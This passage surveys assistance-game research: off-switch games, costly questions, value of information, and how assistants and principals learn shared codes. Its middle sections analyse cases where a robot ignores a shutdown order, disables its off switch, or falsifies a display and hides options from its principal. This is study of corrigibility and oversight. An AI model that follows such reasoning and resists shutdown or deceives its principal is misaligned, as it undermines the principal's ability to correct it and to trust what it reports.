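Many systems choose the question that should reduce their uncertainty the most, because this reduction is often easier to calculate than the question's value. In the office-supplies example, this works for the first question but not the second. Once the assistant knows that θ exceeds 1/2, asking whether it exceeds 3/4 yields a full bit, the most any yes-or-no question can yield. But the assistant will make 90 paperclips after either answer, so the question is worth nothing. Asking whether θ exceeds 5/9 yields only half a bit but is worth 0.28.

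An assistant that always halves the remaining range would next ask about 5/8 or 7/8. If the answers keep placing θ in the part nearest to 1/2, it makes the mixed batch only after asking about 9/16, its fourth question. The value-based assistant gets slightly more with only two questions.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) chooses questions by how informative they are, because a designer's own tests can miss a preference. In its example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program until it picks the right flight from a sample list, but no flight on the list reveals that she has forgotten about overnight flights. The assistant later buys an overnight flight because it is cheaper.

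Their method offers Alice a small set of reward functions and asks her which is best for the sample list. By leaving out the reward functions that would pick her favourite flight, it can make her choose between two flights she would not otherwise consider, a $6 overnight one and an $8 daytime one. Her choice of the $8 flight reveals her dislike of overnight travel. The method picks the set of reward functions with the largest value of

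$$I=H(w)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(w\mid\theta)\big]$$

where w is her answer and H is entropy. The first term favours questions whose answer is hard to predict. The second removes the part of that unpredictability which comes from noise in her answers, since a question she would answer by tossing a coin is unpredictable but useless.

In simulations with 100 flights and 20 features, Mindermann and colleagues measured regret on new lists of flights. Small random sets of reward functions gave lower regret than one large set after as few as five questions. Larger sets did better at first because they quickly identify the best behaviour on the sample list, but they reveal little about the alternatives. Choosing the small sets for the information they would provide, rather than at random, improved the results further. The simulation assumed that Alice could judge large and small sets equally easily,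 so it probably overstates how well large sets would perform.

An assistant that will face many unfamiliar decisions can't know which of its principal's preferences will matter, so it is sensible to choose questions by how much they reveal about those preferences. For a single known task, this wastes questions on preferences that don't affect the decision. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has four moves in which to collect food and doesn't know how much its principal likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

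Their method repeats three steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in payoff is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that reveals the most about that difference.

In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and it could ask a simulated expert to rate 20 short clips of movement.

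| Way of choosing questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Most information about the difference between good policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by how much they would reveal about the reward was no better than asking at random, because the robot spread its questions over the whole corridor. The better method needed about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the others. Its advantage was small in a simple driving task. Across eight standard movement tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking at random in a few.

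Under the rule proposed by Lindner and colleagues, an assistant can still choose a question that is informative but useless. When the office assistant knows that θ exceeds 1/2, the two batches in contention differ by 90θ − 50. The assistant would ask the useless question about 3/4 because it reveals more about that difference than the question about 5/9 does. Measuring information about which batch is best would avoid this, since the question about 5/9 provides 0.50 bits of that information and the question about 3/4 only 0.12. They considered such a measure but rejected it, partly because it is impractical to calculate over all policies and partly because it ignores how much the choice of policy matters.

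### Asking while there is work to do

A question has an immediate cost, but its benefit comes only later, when the assistant uses the answer. That benefit grows with the number of times the assistant can use the answer. If the office assistant will make ten batches for the same principal, the second question is worth 2.8, compared with 0.28 for a single batch.

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies an assistant that, at each step, either takes one of several actions or asks the principal about one of them, which costs 1. Each action produces one of two outcomes. The assistant doesn't know how likely the outcomes are or how much the principal likes them, and it never sees its reward.

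Several familiar methods fail here, in the sense that their regret, including the cost of questions, grows in proportion to time:

- Thompson sampling only takes actions that might be the best one. A question always loses 1 at once, so the assistant never asks, and it goes on choosing its other actions at random.
- An assistant that asks at a fixed rate pays that price forever. One question every hundred steps costs at least 0.01 per step, however much it already knows.
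- An assistant that explores for a fixed period and then stops has some chance of settling on the wrong action for good.

Information-directed sampling avoids these failures by choosing, at each step, the mixture of actions that minimises

$$\Gamma=\frac{(\text{expected regret at this step})^{2}}{\text{information gained at this step}}$$

The assistant can ask a costly question when it expects to learn enough from the answer, and it asks less often as there is less left to learn. Jeon and Van Roy prove that its regret over T steps grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so its average regret per step approaches zero. In simulations with 16 actions, regret grew even more slowly, at roughly √T. Two other assistants, which stopped exploring after 3,200 and 16,000 steps, often failed to find the best action.

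### Leaving the off switch alone

An assistant can also ask about its principal's preferences by requesting permission to act. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action worth U to its principal. The robot does not know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the principal to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

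A rational principal lets the robot act only if U is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Δ is the value of a message that reveals whether U is positive. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The paper compares this result to the theorem that free information never has negative value. The robot leaves its off switch alone because it receives the message through the switch.

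If the office assistant proposes 90 paperclips and makes the mixed batch when the principal refuses, the proposal's gain over the mixed batch is U = 90θ − 50. U averages −5, so without her answer the assistant would make the mixed batch. Her answer raises the expected payoff by 8.89, so the assistant should make the proposal if her attention costs less than that.

The value of waiting falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. The table assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the error rate at which the robot would do just as well without the principal, assuming she gives the wrong answer equally often whatever U is.

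| Average of U | Value of waiting for a correct answer | Highest useful error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.4% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which the principal is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. If π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot act, and the robot's beliefs are normal with mean μ and variance σ², then

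$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, as a lightning strike might. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. When it is too small, the robot should not wait. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

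A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it less sure of U than the evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, this lowered the payoff, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The value of waiting also depends on the robot having no other source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, use that source and then decide.

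### When the principal's answer is costly

In the original game the principal's answer is free, so an uncertain robot always gains by waiting for a rational principal. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens without this assumption. The principal must spend time and effort on each proposal, and the robot must wait while she thinks. If her answer has cost c, the robot should ask only when Δ exceeds c.

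The cost of communication adds up over a long task. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug or touching each cushion would be safe but nearly useless. If it expects each of 1,000 small actions to be worth 2, with the uncertainty in the table, asking every time would increase the total payoff by about 8.5 but cost 50 at 0.05 per answer.

The best policy is therefore to take some uncertain actions without asking, but still to stop if the principal says so. In the original game, a robot that acts without asking is not "corrigible", because it denies her the chance to switch it off. Freedman and Gleave doubt that such a strict standard is desirable, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Gleave adds in a comment that it is better for the robot to ask only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. A robot that is wrongly certain its principal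 loves vanilla ice cream sees no value in asking, and may not believe her when she asks for chocolate.

Reducing the principal's errors can also require more communication. People find long plans hard to judge, and a robot that expects them to make mistakes has a reason to ignore an order to stop. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking only about short, simple actions, which the principal can judge accurately, but this means asking many more questions.

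A larger vocabulary can help without requiring more questions. In one example, the robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action first, and the principal switches it off. The best robot would ignore the shutdown order and skip only that round, because it could propose something better in the next one. The principal has to use the same order for "not that" and "stop altogether". If she can also say "wait", the robot can take "off" to mean that no other action is worth taking, so it has no reason to disobey.

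Waiting for an answer may put an assistant at a disadvantage even if the principal answers without effort. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, consider two rival nations' AI systems, each of which would wait for human approval if it were the only one. Both may act without waiting if each expects that the other might do the same, because waiting could give the other nation a strategic advantage.

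## Can more communication make the outcome worse?

Free information never makes a lone decision-maker do worse on average. The question is harder with two parties, because each must also predict how the other will respond. A better channel still can't hurt if the principal and her assistant share one payoff, communicate for free and follow the best joint policy available to them. It can hurt if one of them reasons badly or if they want different things.

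### What a well-coordinated pair can count on

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the assistant and the principal may each know something about the world that the other doesn't. The assistant can again act at once, switch itself off or wait for the principal's decision, and in some versions the two can first exchange messages.

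Extra messages cannot make the best achievable outcome worse. Suppose the principal can send three different messages and gains a fourth. Every joint policy that used three messages is still available, because she never has to send the new one. The best policy with four messages therefore does at least as well as the best policy with three. The same argument applies to messages from the assistant.

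Better observations of the world can't hurt such a pair either. This follows from a theorem in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010). In the off-switch setting, one way of distributing information between the parties is at least as good as another, for every prior and every shared payoff, exactly when the parties could reproduce the second from the first by adding noise to their own observations. They may agree on a random rule for adding the noise, but neither may use what the other has seen.

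Without that restriction the theorem would be false. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and an action pays 2 if they differ and loses 1 if they match. If the principal sees one coin and the assistant sees the other, and they can't communicate, their best expected payoff is 3/4. If instead the principal learns only whether the coins match, and the assistant learns nothing, their best expected payoff is 1. Together they have less information in the second case, because neither knows how either coin landed, but the principal knows whether the action will pay 2 or lose 1.

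The theorems guarantee that a good policy exists, but the pair still has to find it. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether a pair can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, even in this one-round game. Communication can make the search easier because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, two parties who share everything they know face the planning problem of a single agent.

### Why the assistant may defer less

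In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, the assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0 of an operating system, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The principal knows which version her computer runs. The four combinations of code and version are equally likely, and not running the code has a utility of 0.

| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
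|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the principal must decide without knowing which code the assistant has. She allows the code on version 2.0, where the average payoff is 2, and refuses it on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1. The pair's expected payoff is 1.

Without messages, the best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code at once and wait when the code is modern, which yields 7/4. The principal learns from the wait that the code is modern, so she allows it to run on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The only remaining mistake is running legacy code on version 2.0.

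If the principal can tell the assistant her version number, the expected payoff rises to 2, the full-information value, because the assistant then knows everything and never needs to wait. One bit from the assistant to the principal is worth just as much. If the assistant tells her which code it has, it can leave every decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a party who knows everything the other knows can decide alone without loss, even if neither knows the full state of the world.

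It would be natural to expect that the more an assistant can tell its principal, the more it will leave to her. Another of their examples shows that this can fail. The assistant sees X, Y or Z, the principal sees one of four situations, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. (One payoff here is 4.5 instead of the original 3, because with the original numbers a policy of always waiting ties for best.)

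| Principal's situation | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −30 | −3 |
| 2 | −30 | 15 | −3 |
| 3 | −30 | −30 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The best policy depends on how many different messages the assistant can send before it acts or waits.

| Size of vocabulary | Best policy for the assistant | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | always wait | 7.5 |
| 2 | wait after X or Y and say which; act at once after Z | 9.875 |
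| 3 | always wait and say what it saw | 10.375 |

With two words, the assistant can't name all three possibilities. If it acts at once after Z, it can use one word for X and the other for Y, where the principal's mistakes would be serious. If it always waited, it would have to use one word for two possibilities, and the pair could expect at most 9.75. Garber and colleagues show that in games of this kind, adding one message can take the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

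Giving the principal better information can also make the assistant wait less often. In a variant of the file-deletion game with three versions of the operating system, if the principal knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always waits and the pair gets 1. If she knows the full number, the pair would get 7/6 if the assistant always waited, but they get 4/3 under the best policy, in which the assistant waits for only one of the two kinds of code.

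Giving the assistant less information doesn't always help either. In an example about fixing bugs, an assistant that can tell "few", "some" and "many" bugs apart waits two-thirds of the time. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only a third of the time, and the payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

In each of these cases, new information lets the pair choose better when to take the action, which may mean that the assistant waits more or waits less. If the payoff covers everything the principal cares about, she loses nothing when the assistant waits less. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out some of her preferences, in which case a designer might accept a lower payoff to keep the assistant deferential. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

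### A principal who misses the hint

The best policy for deleting files asks the principal to do very little reasoning, but other policies work only if she notices what the assistant's behaviour implies. Garber and colleagues also consider one who doesn't. She allows an action whenever its average payoff, given what she sees herself, is positive. Here the six combinations are equally likely:

| Principal's situation | Assistant sees A | Assistant sees B |
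|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose first that she can recognise only situation 3. She allows the action in the other two because its average payoff there is 1/4. The assistant adapts by waiting when it sees A and switching itself off when it sees B, which gives the pair an expected payoff of 1/2.

Now suppose she can tell all three situations apart. In situation 2 the action's average payoff is −1/2, so she refuses it, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3. She wrongly counts the −3, which could never happen if the assistant waited only after seeing A. A principal who realized this would allow the action in situation 2 and still get 1/2.

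In this model, giving the assistant more information never makes the outcome worse, because the assistant can treat the principal's fixed habits as part of its environment. Garber and colleagues defend the model partly by citing experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about each other. An assistant with such a principal may have a reason to give her the less detailed view.

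### Why a helpful assistant may hide things

Emmons and colleagues study such reasons in general. By their definition, an assistant interferes with the principal's observations if it could have taken another action that would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward, but given her more information in Blackwell's sense.

An assistant that shares its principal's payoff often reveals information, even about its failures. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine where logging is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The principal can then run an experiment that has a payoff of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, so without a log the principal does best not to run it. If the assistant switches logging on, the principal can see when the installation failed and run the experiment only when it worked, which raises the expected payoff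 from 0 to 1/2. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the principal observes if the principal responds optimally.

An assistant that does have private information may need to hide something to share it. Suppose the principal asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which of the ten versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whichever version she picks will work. If all ten were available and only one was compatible, the full list would give her a one-in-ten chance of picking it.

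Each removal hides that a version is available. But if the principal knows the assistant's policy, she can also infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish between interfering actions and interfering policies. They prove that there is always a best joint policy in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its actions do. If the assistant has an unlimited channel to the principal, it doesn't need interfering actions either, because it can leave the list alone and tell her which versions work.

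The assistant may also hide information to learn what the principal wants. In another example, the principal chooses a machine for a computing job, and the assistant will later choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. If both machines on offer are of the ordinary kind, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. If the assistant falsifies the display so that one of them appears to be a graphics machine, her choice reveals which kind of machine she prefers, which matters more for the assistant's later choice.

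The right brand is worth 1 to her, and the right kind of machine is worth 10 on the later job. If the assistant considers each preference equally likely, the false display loses her 0.5 on average, because she now chooses without knowing the brands, but gains her 5 later. The trick therefore leaves her better off by 4.5 on average, although if she trusted the display, she would be wrong about what she had chosen.

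An extra channel from the assistant to the principal doesn't remove this incentive, because she is the one with the missing information. She could in theory use her choice of machine as a prearranged code for the important preference, but people usually pick the machine they like. If she can state her preferences in a separate message, the assistant no longer needs the false display. Emmons and colleagues prove that unlimited channels in both directions remove both reasons for interference. They add that real messages take time and effort, and that the two parties may not understand each other.

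A simulated shopping problem shows how the amount an assistant should hide depends on what it knows. Each of five products has two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The principal sees one quality of each product. The assistant sees the other quality of some of them, and can communicate only by hiding products from her. When the assistant saw none of the qualities, hiding any product lowered the payoff. The more qualities it saw, the more products it was worth hiding.

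The results are easy to calculate for an assistant that sees the second quality of all five products and a principal who always picks the best product by the quality she sees:

| Products hidden | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 1.417 |
| 3 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 1.333 |

Hiding four products amounts to choosing for her without using anything she knows, while hiding none makes no use of what the assistant knows. If the two could pool their information by talking, they could expect about 1.477, which is more than they can expect from even the best amount of hiding.

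### Detail that leads to mistakes

A principal may also decide worse with more detail because she makes errors. Emmons and colleagues use a common model in which a person choosing between two options picks the better one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where d is the difference between their expected payoffs and β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect accuracy. She makes more mistakes when the options are close.

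In the paper's example, the principal must run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0 to her, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can give her a full manual, which shows which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, which shows only which is better. A perfect decision-maker would get 4 on average with either document.

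With the summary, the better setting is always worth 4 more in expectation. At β = 1 she chooses wrongly 1.8 per cent of the time, and her expected payoff is 3.93. With the manual, she almost never chooses wrongly when the better setting is worth 7 more, but she does so 27 per cent of the time when it is worth only 1 more. Her expected payoff is 3.86, so the extra detail roughly doubles the loss from her mistakes.

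The advantage of the summary depends on how reliable she is:

| β | Expected payoff with the manual | Expected payoff with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

A very unreliable principal does better with the manual, because knowing that 7 is at stake makes her much more careful. The two are equally good at a β of about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any single decision, full detail is at least as good when β is low enough. When β is high enough, leaving out detail is better if the omitted detail reveals only how much better the best option is, and never which option is best.

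Neither party has private information to exchange in this example, so letting them talk would not remove the incentive to hide the manual. The result depends heavily on the model of error. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread than a summary, but the formula doesn't include length, and they didn't test this on people. Someone who found the correct setting in the manual and used it would have no reason to prefer the summary.

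### When the two want different things

A conflict of interest limits communication even if both parties reason perfectly and the channel has no noise. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse an informed sender whose messages don't directly affect either party's payoff and a receiver who chooses an action that affects them both. They find that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible values of her information into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value.

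In the earlier problem of setting the share of paperclips in a batch, the loss was (a − θ)² and θ was uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose the assistant's maker earns more from staples and has built it to aim for θ − b. If the assistant believed whatever number the principal reported, she would report θ + b to get the share she wants. The assistant would expect this and discount her report, so she would exaggerate further, and no exact report would be believable.

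She can still communicate roughly. Suppose b = 0.1 and she says "low" or "high". The boundary between the two words can't be at 0.5, because the assistant would then set the share at 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", and a principal with θ = 0.45 would say "high". The code is stable only if a principal on the boundary is indifferent between the words, which puts the boundary at 0.3. The assistant then chooses 0.05 after "low" and 0.55 after "high", and both are 0.25 away from what a principal on the boundary wants.

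With more words, the same condition must hold at every boundary, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length w, their lengths add up to

$$Nw+2N(N-1)b=1$$

Since w must be positive, N messages are believable only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.1 this allows two messages but not three.

| Bias b | Most messages she can make believable | Loss from what the assistant doesn't learn | Same loss with as many messages and no bias |
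|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0208 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0093 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |

The bias adds a further b² to her loss in every row. If the two shared a payoff, they could make the loss as small as they liked by adding messages. With b = 0.1, adding messages does not bring the loss below 0.0308, because the assistant has no reason to believe finer distinctions. When the bias is 0.25 or more, she does no better by sending a message than by saying nothing.

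Making the channel less reliable can even help. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, trace this idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. She sends it in only one of two possible situations. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this ambiguity makes communication possible where reliable messages would have failed.

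Blume and colleagues prove that in the uniform example, a small amount of noise improves the result for almost every level of bias. With b = 0.1, suppose the channel garbles 0.8 per cent of messages and each of these arrives as "very low". The principal can then use three words: "very low" for θ below 0.04, "low" up to 0.32 and "high" above that. When the assistant hears "very low", it estimates θ at 0.1 instead of 0.02, because the message may be garbled. It therefore cuts the share of paperclips less sharply, which makes a principal whose θ is below 0.04 willing to say so.

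The loss from what the assistant doesn't learn falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Blume and colleagues prove that the right amount of noise does as well as any communication device, including an impartial mediator who passes messages between the principal and the assistant. Most of the loss therefore remains unless someone changes the assistant's goal.

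## How do the two learn what the messages mean?

A clear message can be worse than no message if the assistant doesn't know the principal's code. Suppose the assistant asks "paperclips or staples?" and takes each answer to mean the opposite. It makes 90 staples for principals whose θ averages 3/4 and 90 paperclips for those whose θ averages 1/4, so it earns 22.5 on average. It would have earned 50 by ignoring the answer and 67.5 by reading it correctly.

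### Several codes that work equally well

Words like "paperclips" have a meaning that both parties already share, but a beep or a gesture may not. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which two states and two messages allow two perfect codes, each the reverse of the other. With three messages for three batches, there are six. The payoffs don't favour any of them, so a principal and an assistant who both reason perfectly may still settle on different codes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem to later work. Their optimal joint policy is the best the pair can do if they coordinate perfectly before the principal sees θ.

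An assistant that suspects it has the code backwards should obey the answer only if the chance of this is below 7/18, the same threshold as for a noisy answer. But repeating the answer doesn't help in this case, because the assistant would misread it the same way every time, whereas noise can affect each answer separately.

Seeing the payoff does help the assistant. Suppose both codes are equally likely, each batch comes with a new θ, and the assistant responds to the first word it hears by making 90 paperclips. If the payoff is above 45, θ was above 1/2, so the word meant "paperclips". Guessing the code yields 45 on average instead of the mixed batch's 50, but knowing it afterwards adds an average of 17.5 to every later batch. An assistant that always makes the mixed batch gets exactly 50 each time, so it never learns what the words mean.

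The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in 1969, with signals that have no meaning at the start. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, study a simple learning rule for two players. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If the act fits the state, each player adds another ball of the same kind to that urn.

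Earlier work proved that these players end up with a perfect code when there are two equally likely states and two signals. Hu and colleagues prove that larger games can end with a flawed one. With three states and three signals, the players may come to use one signal for two of the states and the other two signals for the third state. They then succeed only two times in three, and the sender can't fix the code alone, because the receiver takes both of the other signals to mean the third state.

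### Is the principal teaching?

When the assistant learns from a principal's ordinary actions, it also has to judge whether she chose them to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person "literal" if she simply pursues her goal and "pedagogic" if she acts to teach a literal-minded robot her goal. A robot can assume she is either.

In their example, a person shows a robot a route. The robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3, and if it assumes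 she is teaching, it is certain that the grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan rank the four combinations by the payoff U that the person and the robot share. Write P for pedagogic and L for literal, with the person's behaviour first and the robot's assumption about it second. Then

$$U_{PL}\le U_{PP},\qquad U_{LL}\le U_{PL},\qquad U_{LT}\le U_{LL}\quad\text{with } T=P$$

The first and last inequalities hold because a robot responds best to a person when it correctly expects a teacher (the first) or a literal person (the last). The middle one assumes only that teaching a literal-minded robot does no harm. So mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better than the opposite mistake on any task.

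They also tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each participant crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so the robot had to distinguish eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn points equal to the learner's score.

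As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal-minded robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the literal-minded robot, though not significantly. It did outperform the literal-minded robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

One reason is that people differ. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the participants asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot built on the teaching model fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the teaching-model robot was still the more accurate of the two in that simulation, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways.

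Milli and Dragan construct a case in which the model that better predicts what people do is worse at inferring what they want. Some actions already reveal the goal, so a model can get better at predicting how often people take them without getting better at inferring what they want.

### A code that both can work out alone

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the assistant that expects the person to teach it. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

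A literal-minded robot knows that someone who wants A will always place her block at the side, while someone who wants B will do so half the time. If its prior probability for A is b, then seeing a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When b is below 1/3, this is less than 1/2, so the robot puts the last block on top. A person who wants A then can't get it, however carefully she chooses her move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

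An obvious code would solve the problem, with a block at the side meaning A and a block on top meaning B. Using it sacrifices nothing, because someone who wants B can start with either block. The pair can find this code without discussing it. A person who wants B can work out that a literal-minded robot is slightly more likely to misunderstand her if she starts at the side, so she starts on top. A robot that follows her reasoning will then read a block at the side as A. Both reason from the same literal behaviour, so they arrive at the same code. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning produces an optimal joint policy whenever it gives each goal its own signal and signalling sacrifices nothing.

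They argue that this robot is more responsive to people, whether or not those people mean to teach. But a literal person who wants B and happens to start at the side will now get A. The table shows how often the pair builds the right shape when one person in five wants A.

| | Robot assumes she is literal | Robot assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She is literal | 80% | 60% |
| She is teaching | 80% | 100% |

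These figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking. The robot that expects teaching does better overall only if more than half of the people teach, and that threshold rises to 89 per cent if only one person in twenty wants A. The literal-minded robot does better on average with literal people, but it never builds A, so it fails everyone who has that rarer goal.

### Learning a code from results

Without a code that both can work out in advance, the pair must learn one by trial and error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first algorithms for learning one that are both efficient and provably good. The pair plays T rounds. In each round, the principal observes a new θ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, then responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Afterwards, the principal can work out what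 any other pair of actions would have earned, but the assistant learns only the reward for the actions they took.

The paper measures success by "assistance regret". Its benchmark is the best fixed joint policy in hindsight, in which the principal's action depends only on θ and the assistant's response only on that action:

$$\alpha\,\max_{\pi^H,\pi^R}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H,\pi^R;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta_t)$$

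The first sum is what the best joint policy would have earned, and the second is what the pair did earn. The pair aims for a share α of the first sum, where α is between 0 and 1. If regret grows more slowly than T, the pair's average shortfall per round from that share shrinks to zero.

The pair has to be compared with the best joint policy that uses the same channel. If the office principal has only two words, that policy averages about 67.5 over a long series of batches, while an assistant that knows θ averages 67.78.

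Learning what the messages mean is hard for two reasons. First, there are far too many joint policies to compare one by one. With ten actions for the principal, ten for the assistant and twenty possible values of θ, the principal has 10²⁰ possible rules and the assistant has 10¹⁰, which makes 10³⁰ joint policies. Second, no one controls both parties, so each has to learn while the other is still changing.

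### Choosing a set of responses

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first imagine a central planner who chooses both rules. Once the planner has chosen the assistant's rule, the principal's is easy to find: for each θ, she picks the action that leads to the best result. The planner therefore needs to choose only the assistant's rule, which amounts to a set S of action pairs, with one response for each of the principal's actions. For a given θ, the set is worth

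$$V_\theta(S)=\max_{(a^H,a^R)\in S} r(a^H,a^R;\theta)$$

This value has diminishing returns. That property, called submodularity, also makes it possible to build good menus greedily. In the office-supplies example, where the principal's words don't affect the stock, the pair gains less from adding a word for "staples" when it already has more words.

| Batches the principal can already ask for | Payoff before | Payoff after adding staples | Gain |
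|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| paperclips | 45 | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| mixed | 50 | 58.9 | 8.9 |
| paperclips and mixed | 58.9 | 67.8 | 8.9 |

As with menus, a greedy planner limited to two words misses the best pair because it starts with the mixed batch. With three words, its result rises from 50 to 58.9 and then to 67.8, so it finds the best code.

The paper's planner instead lets action pairs enter the set in fractions, so the response to a word might be half "paperclips" and half "mixed batch". This makes the problem smooth, so standard algorithms can handle it by adjusting the fractions a little after each round. A random procedure then converts the fractions into a definite response for each word.

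The guarantee covers only a share of the benchmark because of the rounding. Suppose n different action pairs would each satisfy the principal, and each is in the set with weight 1/n. In the smooth version, these weights add up to one good pair for certain. If the procedure rounded each pair independently, it would leave out all of them with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as n grows. The planner can therefore guarantee a share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

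In the office-supplies example with two words, the approximation guarantees only 63 per cent of 67.5, or 42.7, which is less than the assistant would earn by ignoring the principal. The pair may do much better than this minimum. In a game this small, the planner doesn't need the approximation, because the assistant has only nine possible rules and the planner can compare them all.

### A steady principal and a quick assistant

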